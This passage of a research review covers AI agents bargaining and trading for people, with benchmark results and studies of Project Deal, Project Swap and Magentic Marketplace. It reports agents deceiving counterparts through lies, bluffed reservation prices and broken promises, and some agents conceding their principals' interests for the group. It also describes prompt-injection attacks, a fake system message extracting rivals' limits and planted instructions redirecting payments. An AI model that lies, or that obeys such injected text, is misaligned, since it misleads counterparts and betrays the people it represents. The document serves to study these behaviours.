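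When a deal covers several issues, some models create more value than trained people. Zhu and colleagues used a job-offer case from a business-school negotiation course. Each side knew only its own payoffs, and the two could exchange messages for up to six rounds. Twenty-three pairs of MBA students at the end of their course achieved an average of 87 percent of the largest possible surplus. The researchers then had copies of each model negotiate with each other, first unaided and then with software that prompted them to track the other side's likely preferences and plan each round.

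| Pair | Share of the possible surplus, unaided | With the added software |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 96% | 97% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 92% | 94% |
| **MBA students** | 87% | – |
| **Grok 3** | 85% | 96% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 80% | 90% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 75% | 86% |

Without the software, Claude and Gemini did significantly worse than the students, but with it no model did. This suggests that the weaker models could make good trades between issues but didn't reliably look for them. However, across several multi-issue cases, the software reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of correct calculations from 80 to 57 percent, perhaps because the model had more text to keep track of.

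### Claiming a share

Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate against GPT-5. Over 68 sessions of a case about the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60 percent of the surplus and the students 40 percent. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students both with and without the added software. But it was always the buyer, and no students played this case against each other, so part of its advantage may have come from the buyer's role.

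A second case, a job offer with several issues to negotiate, avoided this problem by assigning the roles at random. The students, who had just been coached on that kind of negotiation, took 54 percent of the surplus, and GPT-5 with the added software took 46 percent. With only 40 sessions, this difference could easily be chance. GPT-5 therefore seems roughly as good as a trained student, and probably better at haggling over a single price.

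*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) reports a similar result for larger groups. The study compared 216 people with language models and with statistical programs built for the game. People and language models earned about the same in total. The statistical programs earned the most. They made aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected.

TERMS-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, has the cleanest design for comparing models with each other. The opponent is a program with a hidden reservation price, a hidden degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It chooses each move by a fixed formula, and a language model puts the move into words. Every agent played the same 1,800 negotiations, including some in which no deal was possible. After each round, the agent also had to estimate the opponent's hidden traits.

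| Agent | Possible deals reached | Share of surplus | Error in beliefs about the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 98.2% | 66% | 0.229 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99.7% | 64% | 0.271 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 99.2% | 61% | 0.228 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 |
| **Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro** | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 |
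| **Simple rule: always concede 30% of the remaining distance to the limit** | 99.9% | 39% | – |

The simple rule earned twice as much as GPT-4o-mini, but every newer model beat the rule. Small differences in share can matter over many deals. In a version where agents traded repeatedly and paid running costs, the five strongest models ended with $380 to $443 on average. Grok 4.20 ended with $110, and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions.

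Accurate beliefs about the opponent raised an agent's share surprisingly little. Gemini earned more than Grok, even though Grok's beliefs were the most accurate and Gemini's the least. No leading model's beliefs became more accurate as the negotiation went on. The researchers gave some agents the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1 percent of the gap between its payoff and that of the best strategy they could calculate. When they told it the opponent's actual traits, it did slightly better than that strategy. Claude could therefore exploit traits it knew for certain, but it made poor use of probabilities.

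In the supply-chain study, agents responded to patience in the direction Rubinstein's model predicts, but too weakly. When the shop was impatient and the supplier patient, the shop should have received about 13 percent of the surplus but got 40 percent. With the roles reversed, it should have received 91 percent but got 71 percent. All nine language models divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts.

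The study suggests tuning the patience stated in an agent's prompt, which need not match what delay costs the firm. The best setting varied with the agent's role and model. Stated patience could affect the split in the experiment because each agent's prompt included both sides' patience. In a real negotiation, the other side would have only the agent's claim that it can wait. That claim is cheap talk, and every bargainer would like the other side to believe it.

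### What the words do

In the supply-chain study, free text around the offers changed how the surplus was split, although it should have had no effect because the equilibrium depends only on the offers. When copies of GPT-5-mini negotiated, removing the text raised the shop's share from 42 to 51 percent. With two of Google's models, removing it shifted the split in the supplier's favour.

Some shops also tried to mislead. A shop with high demand wants the supplier to think demand is low, because it can then pay less. The researchers classified the agents' reasoning turn by turn and found high-demand shops imitating low-demand ones in 14 percent of turns on average. But they imitated least when the shop was impatient, which is when theory says they should do it most. Shops that made the first offer generally gave the truth away, asking for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it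 was low. (In this part of the game, revealing the truth is also the equilibrium.)

Zhu and colleagues measured how often language models lied in negotiations. They had a language model look for lies in the transcripts without telling it which models were negotiating, and checked its judgments against those of people and other models. In negotiations between different models, the lie rate was 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2, 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11 percent for Grok 4. Lying was often more common when the models negotiated only the price. With one issue instead of several, the lie rate rose from 23 to 50 percent for Sonnet and from 6 to 47 percent for o4-mini. The researchers suggest that most persuasion in a pure price negotiation relies on claims that no one can check, such as a rival quote.

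Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to do slightly better. An agent that always lied to an opponent that never did would be expected to get about 3 percentage points more of the surplus than if both were equally honest. This is a correlation, so lying may not have caused the gain. The gain is also small, and a principal who expects to deal with the same people again would probably lose more from being caught. A judge model also rated each agent's reputation, and agents with better ratings than their opponents tended to get a smaller share. GPT-5.2 had one of the best ratings despite lying in about a third of cases, so a good rating is weak evidence of honesty.

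Language agents can bargain worse when an opponent's wording reveals its real stance. In TERMS-Bench, some scripted opponents used wording that reflected their stance, while others used wording that revealed little. All 13 agents got a smaller share against the more revealing opponents, by between 1 and 6 percentage points, even though a skilled listener should do at least as well with the extra information. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly words led the agents to concede too much and that pressure also disrupted their bargaining. The loss was smaller in a version based on real Amazon products, where the agents could use a public reference price.

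### Warmth, dominance and a trick

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of bargaining style, an online competition that MIT held in February 2025. Participants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other, which produced 180,098 negotiations in total. The agents reached a deal in 75 percent of the table negotiations and in 63 to 69 percent of the others.

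GPT-4.5 then rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (such as showing empathy) and dominance (such as pushing one's own interests). The table below uses the researchers' estimates to show how results differed for an agent whose instructions scored 50 points higher on warmth but the same on dominance.

| Negotiation | Average result, counting failures | Difference with more warmth | Difference when there was a deal |
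|---|---|---|---|
| **Table** | $37 | +$6 | −$6 |
| **Chair** | $28 | +$3 | −$1 (could be chance) |
| **Employment contract** | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
| **Rental contract** | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they tended to get worse terms in them. Farrell and Gibbons's keen buyer faces a similar choice and accepts a higher price to keep the negotiation going. Dominant agents got better terms for the chair and the employment contract, but dominance had no clear effect on terms in the other two cases. Dominance also made conversations longer.

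These effects are modest, with the two traits together explaining at most 1 percent of the variation in what agents earned from one negotiation to the next. Participants also chose their own instructions, so warm instructions may have differed in other ways, such as by being more carefully written. After seeing their agents' results between rounds, participants on average made the agents less warm and more dominant. The final results suggest that most participants would have done better if they had kept their agents as warm as before.

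MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it didn't earn much either. "Therapist 2.0" built rapport, then used what it learned to get as much as possible, and did well on both counts. The overall winner, "NegoMate", analyzed its priorities, its limits and the other side's likely aims before each negotiation, and kept this analysis hidden.

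Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means inserting text that a model mistakes for a legitimate instruction. It sent what looked like a system message asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. It added that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible." If the other agent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a line recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

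This got Inject+Voss some of the best terms in the competition, but it ranked near the bottom on opponent satisfaction, which counted toward the overall result. Cheap-talk theory explains little about such a message. A rational bargainer would have no reason to answer it honestly, so it works only on an agent that mistakes a rival's message for an instruction from its own side. Such an agent can't protect its reservation price, however well it bargains otherwise.

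### How far the results carry over

An agent's results depend heavily on its opponent. In the supply-chain study, when two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated, the shop, which was the buyer, got 91 percent of the surplus. Qwen3-Max was a very weak seller, which helps explain the shop's large share. Against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, it kept only 27 percent of the surplus as a seller. Two copies of Gemini divided the surplus almost evenly, but against the other two models Gemini took 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller.

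The chance of a deal can depend on which models are paired. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models generally reached more deals with others from the same series. A single score for bargaining skill is therefore of limited use to a principal who doesn't know which model their agent will face.

A scripted opponent makes the comparison fair, but agents may do well by exploiting the script. The program in TERMS-Bench walks away only after several rounds, and only if the current offer is beyond its limit, so an agent can open with an extreme demand at little risk. The same approach could do badly against opponents like those that abandoned "The Art of the Deal". No one has yet tested whether the agents that do best against the script also do best against people.

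Memorised cases could also distort results. Business schools reuse their negotiation cases, and a model that had read the teaching notes might know what the other side secretly wants. Zhu and colleagues adapted their cases and argue that a live opponent leaves no fixed answer to memorise. Their argument applies better to how the two sides divide the gains than to their private information, which a model might still recall. Future models may also train on the study's published transcripts. TERMS-Bench draws its reservation prices at random, so an agent can't recall them.

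It is also unclear how well findings about one generation of models apply to the next. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) concluded that better models don't bargain better, but it tested only four small OpenAI models. The 2026 studies cover a wider range of models and find large improvements since GPT-4o-mini, though not with every release. Claude Opus 4.7 took a slightly smaller share than Opus 4.6 in TERMS-Bench, and GPT-5.2 created slightly less value than GPT-5 in the job-offer case. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that newer models still had distinct bargaining styles and gave too much weight to the first numbers mentioned.

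The findings about warmth may be especially fragile because they all come from GPT-4o-mini. Warm agents came out ahead by avoiding failed negotiations, which are common with GPT-4o-mini. It missed nearly half of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench, while most newer models miss fewer than 3 percent. If newer models rarely fail to agree, warmth can do little to help them and could still get them worse prices. But ruthless instructions might make newer models walk away more often too. Repeating the competition with these models would be the best way to find out.

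## What happens when agents trade in markets on people's behalf?

Language agents can already buy and sell real goods for people, who are mostly satisfied with the results. But people with weaker models get worse prices, apparently without noticing, and agents miss opportunities because they know too little about what their principals want. Most laboratory bargaining tests can't reveal this second problem, because the experimenter tells the agent exactly what each deal is worth. In a market, the agent has to work that out and find someone to trade with.

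### Strong and weak agents in Project Deal

The bicycle sale between Rowan and Celine was one of 186 deals in Project Deal's real market. The agents listed more than 500 items, and the deals totaled just over $4,000. Anthropic gave each of the 69 participants a $100 budget, which it paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent. The intake interviews, which also covered prices and negotiating style, took less than ten minutes.

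Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned only at the end how the markets differed and that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one.

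People in the mixed markets got their models at random, so the comparison between models is fair. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals per person** | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| **Likelihood that a listed item sells** | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
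| **Price when selling the same item** | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| **Price when buying the same item** | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| **Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7** | +0.22 | 37.8% |

The average price was $20.05, so a buyer or seller represented by the weaker model lost about an eighth of the price of a typical item. Some of the differences were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a folding bike when Opus represented the seller, Celine, and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

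The price differences may not come from haggling alone. Although the models were assigned at random, who traded with whom was not random, and Opus may have been better at finding promising trading partners. Anthropic acknowledges that this could make the price estimates too high.

The better prices are also a transfer from one participant to another, so they don't make the group richer. The two extra deals per person might make it richer, but Opus users may have just reached deals before Haiku users could. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. The comparison is rough because one of those three was also all-Opus, but it gives no evidence that better agents for everyone would increase trade.

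These figures suggest that people could end up in an arms race. Suppose the stronger model costs $1 more per deal. A seller who upgrades gains $2.68 and a buyer who upgrades saves $2.45, whichever model the other side uses, so both have a reason to pay for it. But if both upgrade, the price rises by only 23 cents, and each is roughly $1 worse off than if neither had, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The upgrade would be worth its cost to the pair only if it also led to deals they would otherwise have missed.

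### Why the losers may not notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and scores near either end meant that the deal favoured one side. Deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their results from the Opus market higher and 11 ranked those from the Haiku market higher.

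Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, but it could also arise if most people mildly preferred the Opus results. The fairness scores are hard to interpret too, since deals that were unfair in opposite directions would average out to 4.

Even so, people in an ordinary market are unlikely to notice when their agent gets them a worse deal. A buyer who pays $22.45 for a lamp doesn't find out that another agent would have got it for $20. Participants in Project Deal gave both models' deals almost the same ratings, even though they could compare four versions of the same market.

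The study has other limits. The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues and had received $100 to spend. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. People who want to exploit an agent can do much more damage. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic employees goaded a shopkeeping agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Still, the participants were enthusiastic, and 46 percent said they would pay for a service like this.

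### Project Swap and the five-minute chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how well agents understood the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Each then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to pitch books and negotiate swaps with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

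Participants also ranked ten books by how much the books interested them, and the researchers used these rankings to score the agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61 percent of the 45 possible pairs of books, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It may be, but the agent would still be wrong about two of every five pairs. A count of matching pairs gives every mistake the same weight, though some do more harm than others. Swapping someone's fourth and fifth choices does little harm, while ranking a book they would never open above their favourite could ruin the trade.

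Once trading began, the agents traded well. The market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. For example, Ana has a biography and Ben has a thriller, and each would rather keep the book they have. But Ana's agent thinks she prefers thrillers, and Ben's agent thinks he prefers biographies, so the agents quickly agree to swap. The trade leaves both people worse off, even though it is perfect judged by what the agents believed. Bargaining skill could not have prevented this.

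This also limits what we can learn from tests that give the agent its principal's payoffs. GPT-5 captured nearly all the possible surplus in the job-offer case, but it knew exactly how many points each term was worth to its side. If it had to infer a job candidate's preferences from a short chat, it might negotiate just as skilfully for a start date the candidate didn't want.

### How much the instructions matter

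People in Project Deal could tell their agents how to negotiate. One participant, Mark, wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Another, Brian, told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who asked for an aggressive approach.

Their agents were not more likely to sell an item by a statistically significant margin. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. They paid an estimated 56 cents more, which could also be due to chance.

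Those results are weak evidence that aggression doesn't work, because participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for a tough negotiator may differ in other ways, so we also can't tell whether the aggressive sellers got $6 more because they asked for more or because their goods were better.

Project Swap provides a better test because the researchers themselves varied the agents' models and instructions, rerunning every trading floor dozens of times. They found that an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report, agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately made concessions, even accepting books lower on their lists so that every agent could get one.

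The two studies are compatible. If toughness has only a small effect, a single market with 69 people could easily miss it, while dozens of reruns could detect it. The style of the instructions made little difference in the MIT competition either.

Instructions can still matter. In the same competition, Inject+Voss got some of the best terms because its instructions included a trick. Anthropic also notes that its finding is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. The general tone of the instructions probably matters less than whether they contain a tactic the model wouldn't otherwise use.

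The cooperative agents raise a different question about whether an agent should give up something its principal wants for the sake of the group. Most people would probably approve in an office book swap. They would be less pleased if their agent accepted a lower salary so that another candidate could be paid more. The right amount of generosity depends on the situation, so the principal should be able to decide it.

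If the model matters more than the instructions, people with weak agents can't make up much of the difference by writing better prompts. According to 凤凰网, Michelle Vaccaro, lead author on the MIT competition study, thinks capable models could provide expert negotiation to people who have no time to learn it and can't afford to hire someone. But she also thinks the strongest agents could widen existing inequalities in bargaining power if their main users are the people with the most resources.

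### A larger market with strangers

Most markets are bigger than an office and include businesses competing for customers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulation of such a market at Microsoft. In the main version, 100 agents represented fictional customers and 300 represented fictional businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features. For example, one wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, and pay. A business's agent could answer questions and send order proposals that listed items and prices. This kept free text separate from binding offers, because a purchase happened only when a customer's agent paid for a particular proposal.

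A search returned only names and descriptions, so the agents had to ask about prices and features. The payoffs made it important to ask. A customer who got everything they wanted gained twice the average price of the items, minus the price they paid. A customer who got only some of it gained nothing but still paid. If the items cost $11 on average, a restaurant that has everything and charges $10 leaves the customer $12 better off, while one that charges $9 but lacks the live music they wanted leaves them $9 worse off.

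Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules that used different information. When the agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models did better than picking either a random restaurant or the cheapest one among those with the right menu. Conversation therefore helped, because it revealed features that the price and menu didn't. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

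More choice made the agents do worse. When the study increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The study describes this as a decline with scale, but the number of customers and businesses stayed the same, and only the list each agent had to consider grew.

Most of the models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists lead to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which fill the model's context and make the first proposals to arrive more likely to be poor. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this test, so its result may understate its ability.

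### The first proposal usually wins

Poor early proposals matter because the agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose the first 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. The researchers describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but the smallest advantage they report is 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. In some cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time.

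These figures show the order of the proposals but not their quality, so we can't tell from them how often an agent missed a better deal. If all the proposals are equally good, accepting the first one saves time and leaves the customer no worse off.

The danger is that businesses would start competing on speed instead of price and quality. Suppose a customer values a meal at $22. If the agent compares proposals, a restaurant has to worry that a rival will charge $10. But if the agent accepts the first proposal that leaves the customer any gain, the fastest restaurant can charge $21. Its rivals then gain more from replying faster than from lowering their prices or improving their food. The businesses in the experiment didn't learn from earlier rounds, so the study doesn't show whether they would make this shift or how quickly.

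Agents would solve part of the problem if they waited a fixed time or collected several proposals before choosing, which adds little delay when replies take seconds. The order in which a search listed the businesses had little effect on the strongest models, so they can consider several options that arrive together.

### Businesses that manipulate agents

Bansal and colleagues also put manipulative text in some businesses' descriptions, including fake credentials (such as a mention in the Michelin guide), invented reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at other restaurants. Two further versions used prompt injection. The milder one contained a fake system instruction to always choose the restaurant, and the stronger one combined an emergency announcement with a claim that competitors were under investigation.

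Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business, and ordinary false advertising also worked on them, especially the two open models.

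An agent that resisted manipulation could still have other weaknesses. Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all attempts to manipulate it, but it was among the agents least likely to wait for a second proposal. A seller could therefore have made a sale by replying quickly, without claiming fake awards.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long lists and early proposals better. The environment is open source, so researchers can repeat the tests with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Adding businesses that adapt would be the most useful change, because a bias that does little harm in a fixed market could become expensive once sellers learn to exploit it.

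### Good bargains for the wrong things

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well, but it didn't know, or didn't take into account, that he needed only one.

An agent that misjudges what a good is worth to its principal can lose more than it gains by haggling. Suppose an agent believes that a bicycle is worth $90 to its principal. It talks the seller down from $75 to $65 and reports a gain of $25. But the principal has nowhere to keep a bicycle and would value it at only $50, so the principal loses $15. The agent saved $10 by bargaining but overestimated the value by $40. This loss can occur even if the agent never exceeds its reservation price, because that price is based on the wrong value.

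Instructions often leave out what the principal considers obvious. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which any sensible person would take to include limits on size, budget and timing. An agent might take the words too literally and ignore those limits. A human assistant could make the same mistake, but after a month would usually know the employer better than an agent does after a five-minute chat.

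When an agent returns with a disappointing book, the principal may find it hard to tell whether the agent misunderstood what they wanted, bargained badly, or did as well as anyone could with the books available. Project Swap could separate some of these causes because participants had ranked the books independently, but an ordinary user has no such record. Keeping a short list of preferences that the user can read and correct would help by exposing misunderstandings before the agent acts on them.

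### When an agent should ask

The simplest remedy is to ask the principal more often. In Project Deal, the agents never consulted anyone after the interviews, and Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. Bansal and colleagues also favour agents that assist people rather than replace them, particularly when the stakes are high.

But every question takes someone's time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents can produce at the company. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents write would take half the working week. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. These figures concern office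 work, but someone with several shopping agents could face the same problem. An agent that waits for approval may also lose the deal to another buyer.

A reasonable rule is that an agent should check with its principal when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of the interruption. Suppose an interruption costs the principal $2 worth of attention, there is a 10 percent chance that the agent has misjudged what they want, and a mistake would waste the whole price. For an item at $12, the median price in Project Deal, the expected loss is $1.20, so the agent should buy it without asking. For the $65 bicycle, the expected loss is $6.50, so the agent should ask first. Under these assumptions, the agent should ask about any item that costs more than $20.

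The weak point in this rule is the 10 percent, because the agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong. The agent that bought the second snowboard could have been very confident that its principal would like it. A spending limit above which the agent must always ask doesn't depend on such estimates, so it would catch some confident mistakes.

The agent's choice of questions also matters. A person who has to rank ten books in advance makes many comparisons that will never affect a trade. Once there is an offer, the agent can ask a single question, such as "Would you swap your thriller for this biography?", and learn the only comparison it needs at that point. Project Swap's results suggest that a few such questions could help more than a better negotiator.

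### The search for negotiation norms

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how agents should negotiate for people. According to 凤凰网, two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company wanted to understand how lawyers protect a client's interests while also considering whether the outcome is fair. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the same report, describes the problem as being loyal to the client without disregarding the other side's interests. Anthropic declined to comment, so these details come only from unnamed sources.

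One source said Anthropic was working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Open questions include how often an agent should consult its user and how wary it should be of other agents. The company reportedly wants agents to be sceptical but not excessively suspicious.

Lawyers are a natural model for these agents because they represent one side and still have duties to others. But lawyers also have a licence and a career to protect, and can usually call the client. Anthropic describes agents as entering the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Norms that work for lawyers partly because of those pressures may not work for agents that have only been trained to follow them. A company can also set norms only for its own models. If one company's agents make fair concessions and another's accept them without making any in return, the first company's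 users will get worse deals.

The Virginia statute and the UNCITRAL model law already deal with contracts that automated systems make. Anthropic's April 2026 statement that the policy and legal frameworks for models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong as a description of contract law. The statute and the model law help determine whether Celine has sold her bicycle, but they don't cover how well her agent had to bargain or whether she should have been told that the buyer had a stronger model.

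Companies are developing ways to record what an agent may do. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must follow. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar idea in Google's payment protocol for agents, developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses "Mandates", documents with cryptographic signatures that let others check that they are genuine and unaltered.

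A signed mandate could help settle a dispute about whether an agent had permission to buy something, though not about whether the purchase was a good one. It could also weaken the agent's bargaining position. If the mandate authorises up to $90 for a bicycle and the seller can read it, the seller learns the most the buyer will pay. The seller needs proof that the agent can commit its principal to the agreed price, but the maximum should stay private.

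## How do agents mislead one another, and can they tell whom to trust?

Language agents often mislead one another without saying anything plainly false, and many trust unreliable sources too much. For example, an agent may want to keep private the highest price its principal would pay. It can refuse to name that price, give a false one, or say something true that suggests a lower one. Researchers need a different test for each.

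### Five ways to mislead

The examples below come from an imaginary seller who would accept $40 for a bicycle with a cracked frame.

| Kind | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| **False statement** | "The frame is sound." | Compare the statement with the facts. |
| **Misleading truth** | "It rode beautifully last summer." (The frame cracked in the autumn.) | Check whether the listener's beliefs move away from the truth. |
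| **Silence** | The seller never mentions the crack. | Compare what the seller knows with what the buyer learns. |
| **Bluff about the reservation price** | "I can't go below $70." | Compare the stated limit with the one in the agent's instructions. |
| **Broken promise** | "I'll hold it until Saturday." (The seller sells it on Friday.) | Compare the announcement with the later action. |

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the frame is cracked, and the remark about last summer lowers this to 10 percent. The remark is true, but the frame is cracked, so the buyer's belief is now 20 points less accurate. A test based on beliefs would catch this, while a fact check would miss it. But the test measures the effect on the listener and is a poor way to judge the speaker's honesty, because a lie that the buyer sees through changes no beliefs, and an honest mistake can change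 them as much as a lie.

A false statement doesn't always mean that an agent intended to deceive. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop in 2025, the model for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. This was almost certainly an error, since the model had nothing to gain by diverting its own shop's income.

A private plan that the agent writes before it speaks, as in the repeated games of Shi and colleagues, is better evidence of intent. Researchers can also ask the speaker. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), agents playing the party game Werewolf privately labelled each of their own statements as honest or as an omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication, and the other players judged the same statements. But honest villagers also labelled many of their statements deceptive, often because they had hedged or held something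 back, so these labels cover much more than lying.

### Games with hidden roles

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves. They kill a villager each night, and by day everyone debates whom to vote out. Mafia and Among Us work similarly. The wolves have to hide who they are, so their deception is weak evidence of what an agent would do when representing a customer. In WOLF, their prompts even included instructions to mislead the others. Wolves can also tell the truth, so *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) warns that a player's role doesn't establish whether a particular statement is true.

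Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2. The prompts gave the hostile players, called impostors, the goal of avoiding detection but didn't specify how. A Gemini model classified 91.2 percent of the deceptive statements as vague or evasive, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." It classified only 2.2 percent as false and 0.7 percent as concealing something. None of these tactics reliably helped impostors win.

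The researchers suggest that safety training penalises plain falsehoods and leaves vagueness as a low-risk alternative. That may be right, but vagueness was also the most common category among the innocent players, so some of it is probably the model's usual style. The figure for concealment is also hard to trust, because a classifier has little to detect in a transcript when a player stays silent.

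In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and Vats (2026) ran 35 games of Mafia with GPT-4o agents and asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the mafia from the transcripts. It did worse on these games than on games between people, and the researchers conclude that the models deceive more effectively. The result could also arise because copies of one model sound alike, which would make the mafia hard to spot regardless of how well they lied.

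### Deception that nobody asked for

Agents also mislead when their instructions don't call for it. In a sustainability game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced what they would do next turn, then did something else 44 percent of the time without permission to lie and 65 percent of the time with it. Some of these mismatches may be honest changes of mind, because the measure compares only the announcement and the action. Direct betrayals stayed rare, at 2 percent or less.

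*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that bidding agents deceived in more than 84 percent of cases when the prompt didn't mention deception. Explicitly permitting deception made their bids more deceptive but no more successful.

Bargaining offers a clearer test because the researcher knows each agent's true limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of five models haggle over groceries for up to six rounds. They prompted each agent with a role, a short persona and a reservation price, and didn't mention lying. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller had a reservation price of $1.32 for a loaf of bread. It said $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", later claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold the loaf at that price. In its private notes, it planned to start high and concede slowly, but the published notes don't mention inventing a limit.

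GPT-5.2 rated the agents' honesty on this scale:

- 0: lies outright about its limit
- 1: makes misleading claims that are technically true
- 2: withholds information without misleading
- 3: is open about its limit but still pursues its own interest
- 4: helps the other side even against its own interest

When only one agent knew both limits, that agent averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, whichever model it ran on. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, found outright lies in 4 to 7 percent of cases for the two Claude models and GPT-5.2 itself. A second judge, GLM 5.2, found them in 10 to 25 percent. By both judges' ratings, these agents usually mislead, but the measured share of outright lies depends heavily on the judge.

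Agents that knew the other side's limit gained nothing from it. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers still took 70 percent of the surplus. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit made bold opening offers, which went beyond that limit in about two thirds of cases. Informed agents made more modest opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible and settled for it.

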